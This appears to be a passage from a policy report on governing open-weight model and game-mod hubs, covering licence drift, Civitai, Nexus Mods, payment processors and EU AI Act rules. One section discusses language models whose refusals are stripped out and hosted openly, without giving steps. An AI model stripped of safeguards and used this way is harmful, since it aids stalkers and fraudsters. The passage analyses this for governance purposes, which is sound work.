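Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% had a use policy in the licence or mentioned in the model card. The permissively licensed models included Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for these models, but neither their model cards nor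 their licences mention it. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face sees a licence that allows any use, and probably never learns that the policy exists.

### One use restriction, from base model to application

Suppose a company releases a language model under a responsible-use licence that forbids using it to harass people. A fine-tuner trains it for role-play and uploads the result to Hugging Face. The licence requires the fine-tuner to pass on the restriction, but Hugging Face lets uploaders choose any licence for the model card, and the fine-tuner chooses Apache 2.0. Visitors to the page then see a licence that allows any use.

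The company keeps any rights it has despite the wrong label, because the fine-tuner can't grant permission that the company never gave. But the label hides the restriction, and a visitor who relies on the label has not agreed to the original terms, so the company would have difficulty enforcing them as a contract.

Someone else then merges this model with a second fine-tune of the same base. Averaging dilutes each fine-tuner's changes but leaves the base weights at full strength, so the person merging can't argue that only half of the restricted model remains. If the second fine-tuner kept the original licence, the restriction would be visible on the second model's page, but the person merging may copy the Apache label from the first model instead.

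Finally, a programmer writes an application that downloads the merged model, and publishes the code on GitHub under the MIT licence. That licence may be correct for the programmer's own code, but a user who looks only there will assume that the whole application is free of restrictions. If this user harasses somebody with the application, they will have broken a rule that three people upstream could have told them about.

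The company's strongest complaint is probably against the first fine-tuner, who accepted the licence and failed to pass it on. The company could also ask Hugging Face to correct the label or remove the fine-tune, but neither step would help the person the user harassed or change copies already in use.

### How often licence terms disappear

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often such losses happen. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for code that used the more popular models. They confirmed that 136,375 repositories loaded at least one of 6,999 models. The researchers sorted the licences into categories and checked whether each application's licence was compatible with that of the model it used.

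The study found licence conflicts in 35.5% of links between a model and an application (128,568 of 362,424). Among applications that used models with special machine-learning licences, which often restrict use, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind. The share was 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 25.3% for copyleft licences. Programmers have dealt with copyleft for decades, which may be why more of them noticed it.

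The 35.5% does not mean that a third of the applications broke the law. The researchers found the applications by searching for a model's name in their code, and many of them presumably fetch the model from Hugging Face without distributing it. In that case, the programmer can put an MIT licence on the code while the model keeps its own terms. Of the conflicts, 109,214 were between a machine-learning licence and a permissive application licence. If none of these counted, the rate would be

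(128,568 − 109,214) / 362,424 ≈ 5.3%

The right figure is probably in between, because some applications include the weights or offer the model as a service. A compatibility table based on the European Commission's licensing tool gave a rate of 3.2%, but the table was designed for ordinary software and misses most use restrictions. The 0.4% figure is more useful here, because it means that someone who reads an application's licence will almost never learn of restrictions on the model inside it.

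Many of the conflicts are easy to resolve. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. The remaining applications would need a different model, for instance because they combine components whose terms contradict each other.

The study followed datasets, models and applications, but not the chain from one model to the next. Laufer and colleagues' family trees of models suggest that licence terms are also lost along that chain, since derivatives tended to have more permissive licences than their parents.

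Even permissive licence terms are often not passed on to the next user. In a second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or similar. It found that 95.8% lacked the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications in the audit, 74.2% had both. Only 5.75% of applications using models with the proper notices kept those notices.

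The researchers warn that a model without its licence text may default to ordinary copyright, leaving nobody else with permission to use it. This seems unlikely to cause trouble when the rights holder chose the licence label, since a court would probably treat the label as evidence of permission. The risk is greater when the uploader has left out somebody else's notice, because that contributor may decide to enforce terms that nobody has enforced before, as happened in the Bukkit dispute.

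### Whether anyone can enforce a use restriction

All of this assumes the developer has rights to enforce. US copyright protects only works with a human author, and an automated training process produces a model's weights. Chae and colleagues cite legal scholars who think weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question. People write the training code and choose the data, but those choices may not count as authorship of the weights.

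If copyright doesn't cover model weights, a developer can't use it against people who never agreed to the licence, and a copyright takedown notice for the weights has no valid basis. Meta sent such notices in 2023 after its first Llama model leaked, and GitHub removed a program for downloading the model. As with Bukkit, the host's compliance did not show that the claim was valid.

The developer would then have to rely on contract. American courts tend not to enforce terms that sit behind a link and that the user never had to accept. Gating the download, as Meta has done for Llama on Hugging Face, helps because users must first click to accept the terms, so they have clearly agreed to them. But one of those users can upload an ungated copy, and people who download that copy haven't agreed to the terms.

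A developer also needs a reason to act against misuse. It gave the weights away, so a misused copy usually costs it no sales, and it may never find out what an anonymous person does at home. Game companies have stronger motives, but even they can't always stop a determined group. In 2016, days before the release of *Pokémon Prism*, a mod eight years in the making, Nintendo's lawyers told its creator to stop. The developers whose names were known complied, but Fuller reports that one anonymous group leaked the mod and another kept developing it through private channels.

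A licence will hardly deter people who intend to commit fraud or harass somebody if the criminal law has not. The usual reply, which is plausible, is that licences can influence everyone else, but the drift figures suggest that many programmers never check the terms. A company with lawyers does check them before building a product on a model, partly because it has assets to lose and customers who ask. Its lawyers may advise against a prohibited use even if they doubt the developer could win a case.

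### Joining model cards, use policies and licences

Chae and colleagues argue that model cards, use policies and licences fail partly because developers treat them separately. A model card can warn of a danger without forbidding any use. A use policy forbids some uses but may not be binding, and a permissive licence contradicts it by allowing every use. Chae and colleagues propose that developers make the three consistent.

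Under their proposal, the card would list the models that a derivative came from, including those whose answers its maker used for training, and describe how the derivative behaved under realistic misuse. Developers would share a standard use policy, attached to the licence. The researchers drafted such a licence by revising Apache 2.0. Their version refers to models and outputs where the original refers to source code, and it covers other rights as well as copyright.

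This would fix Qwen's problem of a policy that nobody sees. But it can't create a copyright in weights that have none, so the revised licence would still depend largely on users' agreement. It would also no longer count as open source, because it limits use. Fine-tuners who dislike restrictions could choose an unrestricted base model, as long as some capable developers keep releasing models under Apache or MIT.

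The researchers accept that lawsuits will rarely work and rely more on hubs, which could show the terms before each download and remove models linked to repeated misuse. They acknowledge that nobody has measured whether such a system reduces misuse.

A licence can give a hub a reason to remove a file without first proving that it caused harm. Hugging Face removed a model of Xi Jinping's voice, for example, because an underlying program's licence prohibited political use. Recent Llama use policies also forbid deliberately removing Meta's safety measures, so a hub could remove a Llama model stripped of them for breaking the licence, without arguing over what its uploader designed it to do. Hugging Face has nevertheless hosted many such models under names that make the removal of safety measures obvious.

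If the company started enforcing that clause, a safety-stripped Llama would disappear from the hub while an equally capable safety-stripped Qwen with an Apache licence stayed up. People who wanted a safety-stripped model could switch to Qwen. To treat the two alike, the hub would need its own rule that applied regardless of the base model's licence.

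## Community moderation and creators' norms

A hub's rules cover more files than its staff can check. Users do much of the remaining work without pay, and they work hardest on the problems that affect them.

### What players do for mod hubs

Players notice problems that staff rarely have time to find, such as a mod that crashes the game after ten hours. They report files that break the rules, warn each other in the comments and endorse the mods they like. But endorsements measure popularity rather than safety, and the *People Playground* virus reached a top-rated list.

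Compatibility takes far more work. A collection of 200 mods contains

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

pairs that could conflict. Nobody tests them all. The person who curates a collection plays with it, fixes what breaks and publishes a set of versions that seem to work together. Other volunteers record known conflicts. LOOT, a free program that sorts the load order for Bethesda's games, relies on a list that volunteers maintain.

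Players also police theft. Someone who recognises a re-uploaded mod may tell its author, post a link to the original and criticise the uploader in public. A fan can recognise a stolen sword design even after the thief has changed the file enough to defeat a hash check. But public shaming can target the wrong person, because the uploader may have had permission or used the same free artwork, so staff still have to settle disputed cases.

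Volunteers sometimes do more specialised work, such as analysing the fractureiser virus. Model hubs get less of this help. Few models on Hugging Face attract any comments, and a hidden fault in a model is harder to notice than a game crash.

### From habits to written rules

A group of twenty modders can agree on what counts as stealing without writing it down. In *Governing online goods*, Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022) compared written rules across about 9,800 *Minecraft* servers, 67,000 Reddit communities and 45 unofficial *World of Warcraft* servers. Communities that were older, larger or more active generally had more rules. On all three platforms, the rules mostly told members how they should behave and seldom set strict requirements.

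This is probably partly because newcomers can't know unwritten customs. But the study shows only a correlation, so rules may also help communities survive and grow. About 87% of the communities came from Reddit, and for *Minecraft* the researchers counted governance plug-ins instead of written rules.

Frey and colleagues also point out that a community starts with rules its founders never chose, because software has default settings. A new Reddit community, for example, lets anyone join until its moderators decide otherwise.

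### How Nexus Mods came to require AI labels

Nexus Mods' policy on AI-made mods developed through several rounds of complaints. The first version, apparently from 2023, allowed AI-generated material. In *AI-Generated Content in Modding*, Nexus Mods promised to remove a mod where appropriate after a credible complaint from the rights holder or from someone the mod harmed, such as a voice actor. Everyone else was told not to report such mods, and people who misused the reporting system risked moderation themselves. A voice actor who had never heard of the site would therefore have had to find the mod before anyone acted.

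Nexus Mods users asked in the comments for compulsory AI labels. The site instead added an optional tag, which authors could apply to their own mods and other users could vote to apply. Users later complained that a single tag covered too much. According to PC Gamer's *Nexus Mods finally tightens the screws on AI*, the site then distinguished between AI-generated content, AI-generated promotional pictures and mods made with minor AI assistance. It also added a way to report wrongly labelled mods and warned that authors who hid their use of AI could face moderation.

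Nexus Mods' current AI policy dates from 3 November 2026. VGC's *Nexus Mods rules out full AI ban despite community backlash* (2026) reports that mod authors must now publicly explain how and where they used AI. Users can filter out tagged mods, and staff check complaints by hand. VGC says existing authors have a 60-day grace period, which would end around 2 January 2027 if it began with the announcement. Walker (2026), in *The World's Biggest Mod Site Makes AI Disclosure Mandatory*, says the period is for "newer mods", so it is less clear how the policy applies to very old ones.

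The policy also changes the default so that anyone who wants to reuse a mod or train AI on it must ask the author first. This gives some protection to authors who never open their settings, though people may not be able to reach authors who have left the site.

Many Nexus Mods users had wanted a ban on generative AI. *Nexus Mods is "pro-human creativity" but anti-banning generative AI* (Kerr, 2026) reports that the site's owner, Victor Folmann, argued that a ban would be impossible to enforce and would encourage mod authors to hide their use of AI. Some commenters remained frustrated by pages full of AI-made thumbnails. Others said AI had made modding accessible to them and felt the new rules targeted them.

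Compulsory labels have a milder version of the problem that Folmann sees in a ban. An honest author loses every player who filters out AI, while a dishonest one keeps them. Let a be the share of mods made with AI, and h the share of those that authors label. After a player applies the filter, the share of visible mods made with AI is

a(1 − h) / (1 − ah)

If 30% of mods use AI and authors label 60% of these, filtering out the labelled mods reduces the AI share of the mods players see from 30% to about 15%. If authors label 90%, the share falls to about 4%. These figures are hypothetical, as the policy is too new for real ones. Folmann concedes that not everyone will comply. Labelling will probably work best for pictures and voices, which players can often recognise as AI-made, and worst for code.

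Modders also got the site to clarify its policy on paid mods. PC Gamer's *World's biggest modding site announces new paid mods policies* quotes a modder who had uploaded many patches for Bethesda's Creation Club and asked whether the patches now had to come down. After more objections, the site consulted Bethesda and decided to treat Creation Club material as official content. The site heard from the people affected by the rule quickly because they were already in the comments.

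### What image-model creators expect of each other

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models as individuals, most of them as a hobby, about how they decide what is responsible. The researchers recruited them through model hubs, social media and personal contacts. In interviews of 75 to 90 minutes, participants described how they worked, reviewed a guideline based on Civitai's and discussed tools for crediting models. The last ten also considered how they would govern a hub.

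Twelve of the 19 creators agreed that hubs must firmly prohibit models capable of serious harm. The other seven did not fully support strict policies, although they too wanted to prevent explicit harm. Some doubted that they could promise a model was safe when they knew little about the base model and couldn't control their own model's users. One had seen other people make pornography with his model against his wishes. Another, who made models for football memes, thought that a ban on real people would stop harmless jokes.

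Seventeen participants relied on other creators for help, mostly in Discord groups. Friends tested unfinished models, suggested training pictures and pointed out errors. One participant showed models of hairstyles to a group first, partly to check whether the pictures were religiously appropriate. These groups can therefore catch some problems before a model reaches the public.

The groups' rules mainly protected members. A person who copied another member's model could be removed from the group, and one participant called being flagged by the group "a big step that nobody is ready to take". But the groups did not strictly enforce rules against models that could cause explicit harm unless the harm affected a member.

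Kang and colleagues conclude that community norms shape creators' sense of responsibility more than formal policies do. Their evidence is suggestive but thin. Four participants said they put their community's rules first, and the observation about harmful models comes from one person. During pilot interviews, the researchers noticed signs that people were giving answers that made them look good. They changed their questions, but creators who felt no responsibility may still have been less likely to volunteer or to admit it.

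Creators also hoped to benefit personally from tools meant to make models more transparent. Several hoped that a visible credit on each generated picture would advertise their work or protect their reputation if somebody misused the model. A hub can use that interest in credit to get better records of who made a model, but it is much less useful for getting creators to disclose where their training pictures came from.

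### Why members get more protection than outsiders

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, without private ownership or orders from the state. She found that in long-lasting communities, most people affected by the rules can help change them, monitors belong to the community or answer to it, and punishments start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI.

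Rules against stealing mods fit this description fairly well. The victim is a member, other members recognise the work, and the thief may want to keep the group's good opinion. Copying a mod doesn't use it up, but creators compete for limited attention. Nine of the creators Kang and colleagues interviewed worried that other model makers would reduce their visibility, in some cases by releasing similar models.

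The table compares this with cases in which the victim is outside the community.

| What somebody does | Who is hurt | Who is likely to notice | What the community can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-uploads a member's mod or model | The member | The member and fans of the original | Shame or expel the uploader and alert the hub |
| Trains a model on an outside artist's pictures without permission | The artist | Perhaps the artist's fans, if the style is recognisable | Expel the maker, though other members may do the same |
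| Uses an adapter to make sexual pictures of a private person | The person depicted | At first only the user, then anyone who receives the pictures | Expel the adapter's maker, but seldom the user |
| Uses a safety-stripped model for fraud | The people defrauded | The victims, who won't know which model it was | Very little without knowing who the user is |

Creators seem to care more about whether the victim belongs to their group than about whether the offence is theft. If they simply cared more about theft than about other harms, they should also object to taking an artist's pictures. But participants in Kang and colleagues' study often collected artwork from the internet without confirming its licence, and many still considered their own models original and wanted hubs to protect them. They argued that training a model on many pictures transforms them, and that the model rarely reproduces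 any one picture. That may be a good legal argument, but they were less forgiving when another creator imitated their models.

Creators still have some concern for outsiders. Most of those interviewed wanted the hub to ban seriously harmful models, even if their own groups did little about them. Hubs can use that support, but they can't expect private groups to enforce such bans.

A hub could let people without an account report models, and it could ask people at risk to comment on proposed rules. Either step would give outsiders some of the influence that modders get from a comment section. The hub would still have to search for adapters of people's likenesses itself, because these steps wouldn't help people who don't know that such an adapter of them exists.

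### What Civitai's users rewarded

Civitai is an example of a community that likes material that hurts outsiders. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images that users had shared there by 15 December 2023. They used the models' tags to class 17% of them as sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" and 24% as deepfakes. Most creators focused on other kinds of model, and over 58% of those with at least three models had made none of either type.

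Sexual models nevertheless attracted more interest. They received 3.32 times as many downloads as other models, 3.22 times as many favourites and 1.92 times as much in tips. If these ratios compare averages, the tips per download were lower:

1.92 / 3.32 ≈ 0.58

Sexual models earned more in total because many more people downloaded them, but they earned about 42% less per download. Their makers may have been responding to attention at least as much as to money. Creators who had shared several sexual or deepfake models also tended to have more followers and more central positions in the site's social network, and they are unlikely to lead a campaign against such models.

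*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, follows Civitai for longer. Its dataset covers 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models up to the end of 2024. The share of images rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This appears to include everything Civitai rated above PG, so some of these images may have been only mildly suggestive. The ratings also came partly from software, and such software more often wrongly marks pictures of women as explicit.

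Estimates for late 2023 vary widely with the definition used. Wei and colleagues found sexual tags on 72% of all images shared by that December, and an earlier study cited by Wagner and Cetinic put the share at 56% in October. The company told the journalist Sharon Goldman that less than 20% of posted content was PG-13 or above. The rise from 41% to 80% is more informative than any of these estimates because it was measured with one rating system, though the company may have changed how it applied the ratings.

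In a sample of about 40,000 images, software identified 6.24 women for every man. Uploaders tagged 21% of the models labelled "woman" as "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those labelled "man". The dataset contained 33,804 adapters that imitated real people. These data predate Civitai's ban on such models in May 2025, so they describe the norms Civitai faced when it introduced the ban, not the site today.

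In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman describes an interview in which the founder, Justin Maier, defended a tolerant policy. Maier, who was raised Mormon and is "not a huge fan of pornography", said that people who made sexual models had improved the technology for everyone. Hobbyists merged these models into others, and a model that learned less about one part of the body could get worse at drawing another, such as fingers. Maier also said that only a small portion of users were bad actors.

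The argument has some force, since merging spreads improvements. Banning sexual models would also have left many of the sexual images in place, because Wei and colleagues found that 37% of them came from models that weren't designed to make them. But improving anatomy doesn't require a model that depicts an identifiable woman without her consent.

### The dispute over safety-stripped models

People who remove safeguards from language models often call refusals censorship. They argue that adults should decide what to ask a program on their own computer, and that legitimate researchers need models that answer. Refusals do hinder legitimate research, as Hugging Face's investigators found after the July 2026 break-in.

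The main objection to removing a model's refusals is that the usual technique removes justified refusals along with mistaken ones. A maker who wants help with a violent novel also removes the refusals that would have hindered a stalker. Supporters can reply that much of the information is available elsewhere. That is true of many single answers, but a capable assistant's help with every step is harder to find elsewhere.

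Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies the technique, says he is torn because the discovery helps researchers understand refusals, and perhaps make them more robust, but also shows people how to remove them.

The two sides disagree partly about publication. A security researcher can use a safety-stripped model privately or share it with colleagues by approving access manually. That meets much of the research need without offering the model to everyone, but under manual approval the maker decides who counts as a researcher. Independent researchers without a known employer would probably find it hardest to get access.

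### Rankings, bounties, badges and required fields

A hub influences its users' norms through what it displays and rewards. Wagner and Cetinic blame Civitai's virtual currency, called Buzz, its votes on which models to feature, and a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. These features plausibly encouraged people to make more of what was already popular. But the study didn't test this, and demand for sexual images could have grown without these features.

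A hub would lose little by removing a leaderboard for celebrity models, even if the removal had only a small effect. General popularity rankings are more useful to visitors, so a hub might keep them but exclude models of real people. It would also have to watch for manipulation of the rankings, which pushed the fake OpenAI repository to the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

Bounties, in which users offer payment for a model or picture, affect behaviour more directly because makers can see exactly what somebody wants. Some of the Civitai bounties that Ghosh and colleagues examined were for a real person's likeness, though nobody knows how many of those models people would have made without a bounty. A hub can refuse such requests before anyone has made a file that others could copy.

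Badges could give creators some of the recognition they want for careful work, such as documenting their training images. There seems to be no published test of whether badges change what people upload to mod or model hubs. A badge for completing a form might also go to creators who are good at filling in forms but less careful in their work.

Making Hugging Face's base-model field compulsory would probably prompt uploaders who merely forgot to fill it in, but it would also produce some false answers. Nexus Mods' new AI labels may provide better evidence of whether uploaders comply with disclosure rules once the grace period ends, if the site checks a random sample of unlabelled mods as well as those that users report.

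Training software can shape behaviour before creators upload a model to any hub. People who train image adapters need a caption for each picture, and many use a program to write them. Wagner and Cetinic found that more than 70% of the adapters they could examine had captions in the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime picture site with many explicit tags. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual tag. These tags don't prove that a creator wanted a sexual model, since the software may have added them without the creator's request. Danbooru's tags can also help with moderation. Haidra, a network of people who share computing power for image generation, uses a program trained on them to block abusive pictures.

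A hub could measure the effect of its design choices with a simple experiment. It could show a required consent question to a random half of the people uploading models of real people, then have staff check a random sample of uploads from each group. Counting only user reports would be misleading, because people outside the community rarely file them.

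## Law, payment companies and the owners of hosting sites

Hubs have also changed their rules under pressure from legislators, payment companies and new owners. The Hot Coffee case, an early one in modding, began with a mod and cost the game's publisher tens of millions of dollars.

### Hot Coffee

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* went on sale for the PlayStation 2 in October 2004 with a sexual mini-game hidden in its code, which players couldn't reach in normal play. Its developer, Rockstar, and its publisher, Take-Two, had not mentioned the mini-game to the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the American games industry's own ratings body. The board rated the game Mature, for players aged 17 and over. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) notes that the board's published rules did not then require companies to disclose content that nobody could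 play without modifying the code. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.)

The PC version followed on 7 June 2005. Two days later, players posted a mod called Hot Coffee that enabled the mini-game, and a later version added nude character images that were also on the disc. On 20 July, 41 days after the mod appeared, the board withdrew the rating. The companies accepted an Adults Only rating, and most retailers then refused to sell the game. Take-Two had to relabel or recall its stock, offer a patch that disabled the scenes and publish a new edition without them. According to the FTC, Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

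The government took longer to act. *Take-Two/Rockstar Settle with FTC over Hot Coffee Mod* records that the House of Representatives voted 355 to 21 to support an FTC inquiry. Take-Two and Rockstar agreed to settle in June 2006. They had to disclose any content relevant to a game's rating and set up a system for checking everything in a game before submitting it. GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* reported that the FTC levied no fine. Martin (2009), in *Take-Two settles Hot Coffee suit for $20M*, reported that Take-Two also agreed to pay $20 million to end a class action.

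The companies were held responsible for material they had shipped themselves, which the mod only unlocked. In 2006 the ESRB also raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, partly because a mod could expose a topless character image already in the game's files. By contrast, nude mods that add new images to *Skyrim* have not changed that game's rating.

Some model derivatives resemble Hot Coffee more than others. A language model whose trained refusals have been removed uses abilities that the base developer left in the weights, much as Rockstar left the mini-game on the disc. An adapter trained on photographs of a stranger adds new material, as the *Skyrim* mods do. Rockstar could delete the mini-game without making the rest of the game worse, but a developer can't easily remove the ability to write malicious code from a model that programs well. Base developers also don't sell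 through shops that can return unsold copies.

### How payment companies changed Civitai

The ratings board and the shops, both private, acted in weeks, while the government took a year. Private companies have also forced the fastest changes at model hubs. Civitai earns most of its money from users who pay to generate images with Buzz, its virtual currency, so it depends on card payment processors. In October, Civitai (2025) told users that payment processors had ordered it in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments.

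Civitai tried smaller concessions. In April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money on it. The processor was not satisfied. Civitai gave users three days' notice that card payments would end, in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), but the processor withdrew a day early, on 22 May.

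On the same day, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even the most innocent. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the US and Europe. Journalists and researchers had criticised these models for years, but Civitai banned them only when it was about to lose its card payments. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, another hub, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason.

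The ban did not bring card payments back to the main site. The number of people who bought Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Civitai had been using gift cards and experimenting with cryptocurrency. In October it turned Civitai Green from a filtered view of the main site into a separate safe-for-work site that accepted cards.

Civitai also stopped users from spending free Buzz, which they earn by taking part in the site, on adult images. It argued that this would deter people who use free resources to test its safety systems with harmful requests. Users could still spend free Buzz on training LoRA adapters, which the company classed as safe-for-work "infrastructure". The rule limited the making of adult images on the site but not the training of adapters that could make similar images elsewhere.

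The October announcement promised that civitai.com would remain the "freedom-first" site, but it later became the safe-for-work site, and mature content moved to a second site, civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* dates the change to April 2026 and attributes it largely to payment companies. A competitor's page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, says civitai.red has the full catalogue and accepts only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* show that civitai.red was still running in November 2026.

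Pressure from payment companies moved legal adult content to a site where paying is harder, which probably discouraged some casual customers. It also ended Civitai's hosting of real people's likenesses, although many of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

### Speed without an appeal

Game shops came under the same kind of pressure. In July 2025 Valve added a rule to Steam against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed a large number of adult games. Days later itch.io, a shop for independent games, hid all its adult games from search and browsing without warning their makers. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to act against games that depicted rape and incest. By the end of the month itch.io had begun to relist free adult games.

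Nobody took clear responsibility for these removals. Mastercard denied judging any game or requiring any restriction. Valve replied that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, but that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. The maker of a removed game had no contract with the processors and could not appeal to Mastercard, which denied making a decision.

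Old work can disappear in the same way. In September 2026 pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists, suspended artists over sexual and violent fiction. Amber V (2026) reported in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* that the site openly named payment processors as the cause and that some of the posts were years old. An artist who had followed the rules when posting could do little to prepare for this.

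The best argument for payment pressure is that it helps people who can't complain or sue, since most private people depicted in adapters don't know that the adapters exist. A card company can make a hub remove all such models within days, whereas a court would normally consider one claim at a time. Card companies are also entitled to avoid business that exposes them to lawsuits.

But Civitai said the payment processors wanted all adult content removed, which would include pictures of invented adults, so the demand had little to do with consent. Civitai did not name the processors, and it had an interest in presenting itself as the victim. If its account is accurate, the ban on real people's likenesses was a by-product of a much wider objection to pornography.

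The hub also gained little by complying, since it lost its payment processor anyway. A payment company could get better results by publishing a narrow condition, such as proof of consent for sexual images of real people, with written reasons and a few weeks to comply. It would act more slowly, but hubs would know which changes would let them keep payment processing.

Pressure from card companies works only on sites that need card payments from the public. Hugging Face also sells services to companies, and a free torrent index may sell nothing, so card companies have the least influence over some of the sites where banned files go next. Other suppliers can matter too, as when the computing company OctoML ended its business relationship with Civitai after an investigation by 404 Media.

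### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A law can name the responsible person in advance, which payment companies rarely do. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the person or company that develops it and first supplies it in the EU. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), when somebody uploads a model to another company's hub, the developer, rather than the hub, is the provider.

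Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore used about

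6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on 1 billion tokens, a lot of text for a hobbyist, takes about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is 5,000 times too little. To reach the threshold, the fine-tuner would need 5 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuners often don't know how much computing power was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 800 times what the hobbyist used.

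Long chains of derivatives don't change the result. The longest chains on Hugging Face involve about 40 people in a row. If each trained on a billion tokens, together they would use 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. In any case, the guidelines apply to each modifier separately, and a plain merge involves no training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances.

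Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a derivative model is, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power but can greatly change what the model will do for a criminal. The guidelines leave some room for this, since the underlying test is whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission also notes that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

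For models with systemic risk, the Commission says in the guidelines that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. This implies that the provider should try to foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, when it assesses a model before release.

There are good reasons to keep the threshold high. A provider's basic duties are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. When a modifier becomes a provider, these duties cover only the modification. Applying them to every fine-tune would burden many thousands of harmless hobbyists, and an anonymous person who makes adapters for sexual deepfakes would probably ignore them.

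A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do, does not qualify for the exemption. A provider can verify users before they download a model without losing the exemption, provided that the checks don't discriminate unfairly.

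### The European ban on nudification tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also added two bans to the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

A provider can break the ban by supplying a system intended for making such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Acceptable safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering prompts and pictures. The ban thus combines tests of intended and likely use, while most hubs' written rules rely mainly on intended use.

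The maker of a web tool that digitally undresses people in photographs would clearly be at legal risk, even if the tool's page described it as a general image editor. AI Forensics found several such tools on Hugging Face. A hub that runs an image generator itself, as Civitai does, may also count as a provider of that generator.

Downloadable files are harder to classify, because the ban concerns AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system, and an adapter is only part of a model. A regulator might argue that an adapter advertised for nude pictures of a named woman is close enough to a finished tool, but the law doesn't clearly establish this. The Act's definition of supply also requires a commercial activity, although the product may be free, so some hobbyists who give away adapters could fall outside the ban.

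The regulation mentions open-source releases directly. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. A provider that has released the weights can publish a better version and warn people, but it can't change existing copies, whereas one that runs a website can change the filter for everyone. The regulation's test also includes whether safeguards can withstand foreseeable evasion "without significant technical modification", so a developer may not be responsible every time a skilled person retrains the model.

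Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban applies to users only if they use a system specifically to make the forbidden material. The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban probably doesn't apply to a pupil who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph at home. Such a case depends on criminal law, and a separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the publication of sexual deepfakes.

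Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, doubted that a new ban was needed because she thought existing law, starting with the Digital Services Act, already went far enough. The Digital Services Act mainly concerns companies that host or pass on what other people publish. The ban adds a duty for people who make the tools, including those who publish them on their own websites.

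Other parts of the AI Act cover only what a model produces. Since 2 August 2026, people have had to label deepfakes, and AI-made content has had to carry marks that software can detect (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A label may prevent a political fake from fooling anyone, but it does little to help a woman shown in a sexual deepfake.

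### What hosts must do when somebody complains

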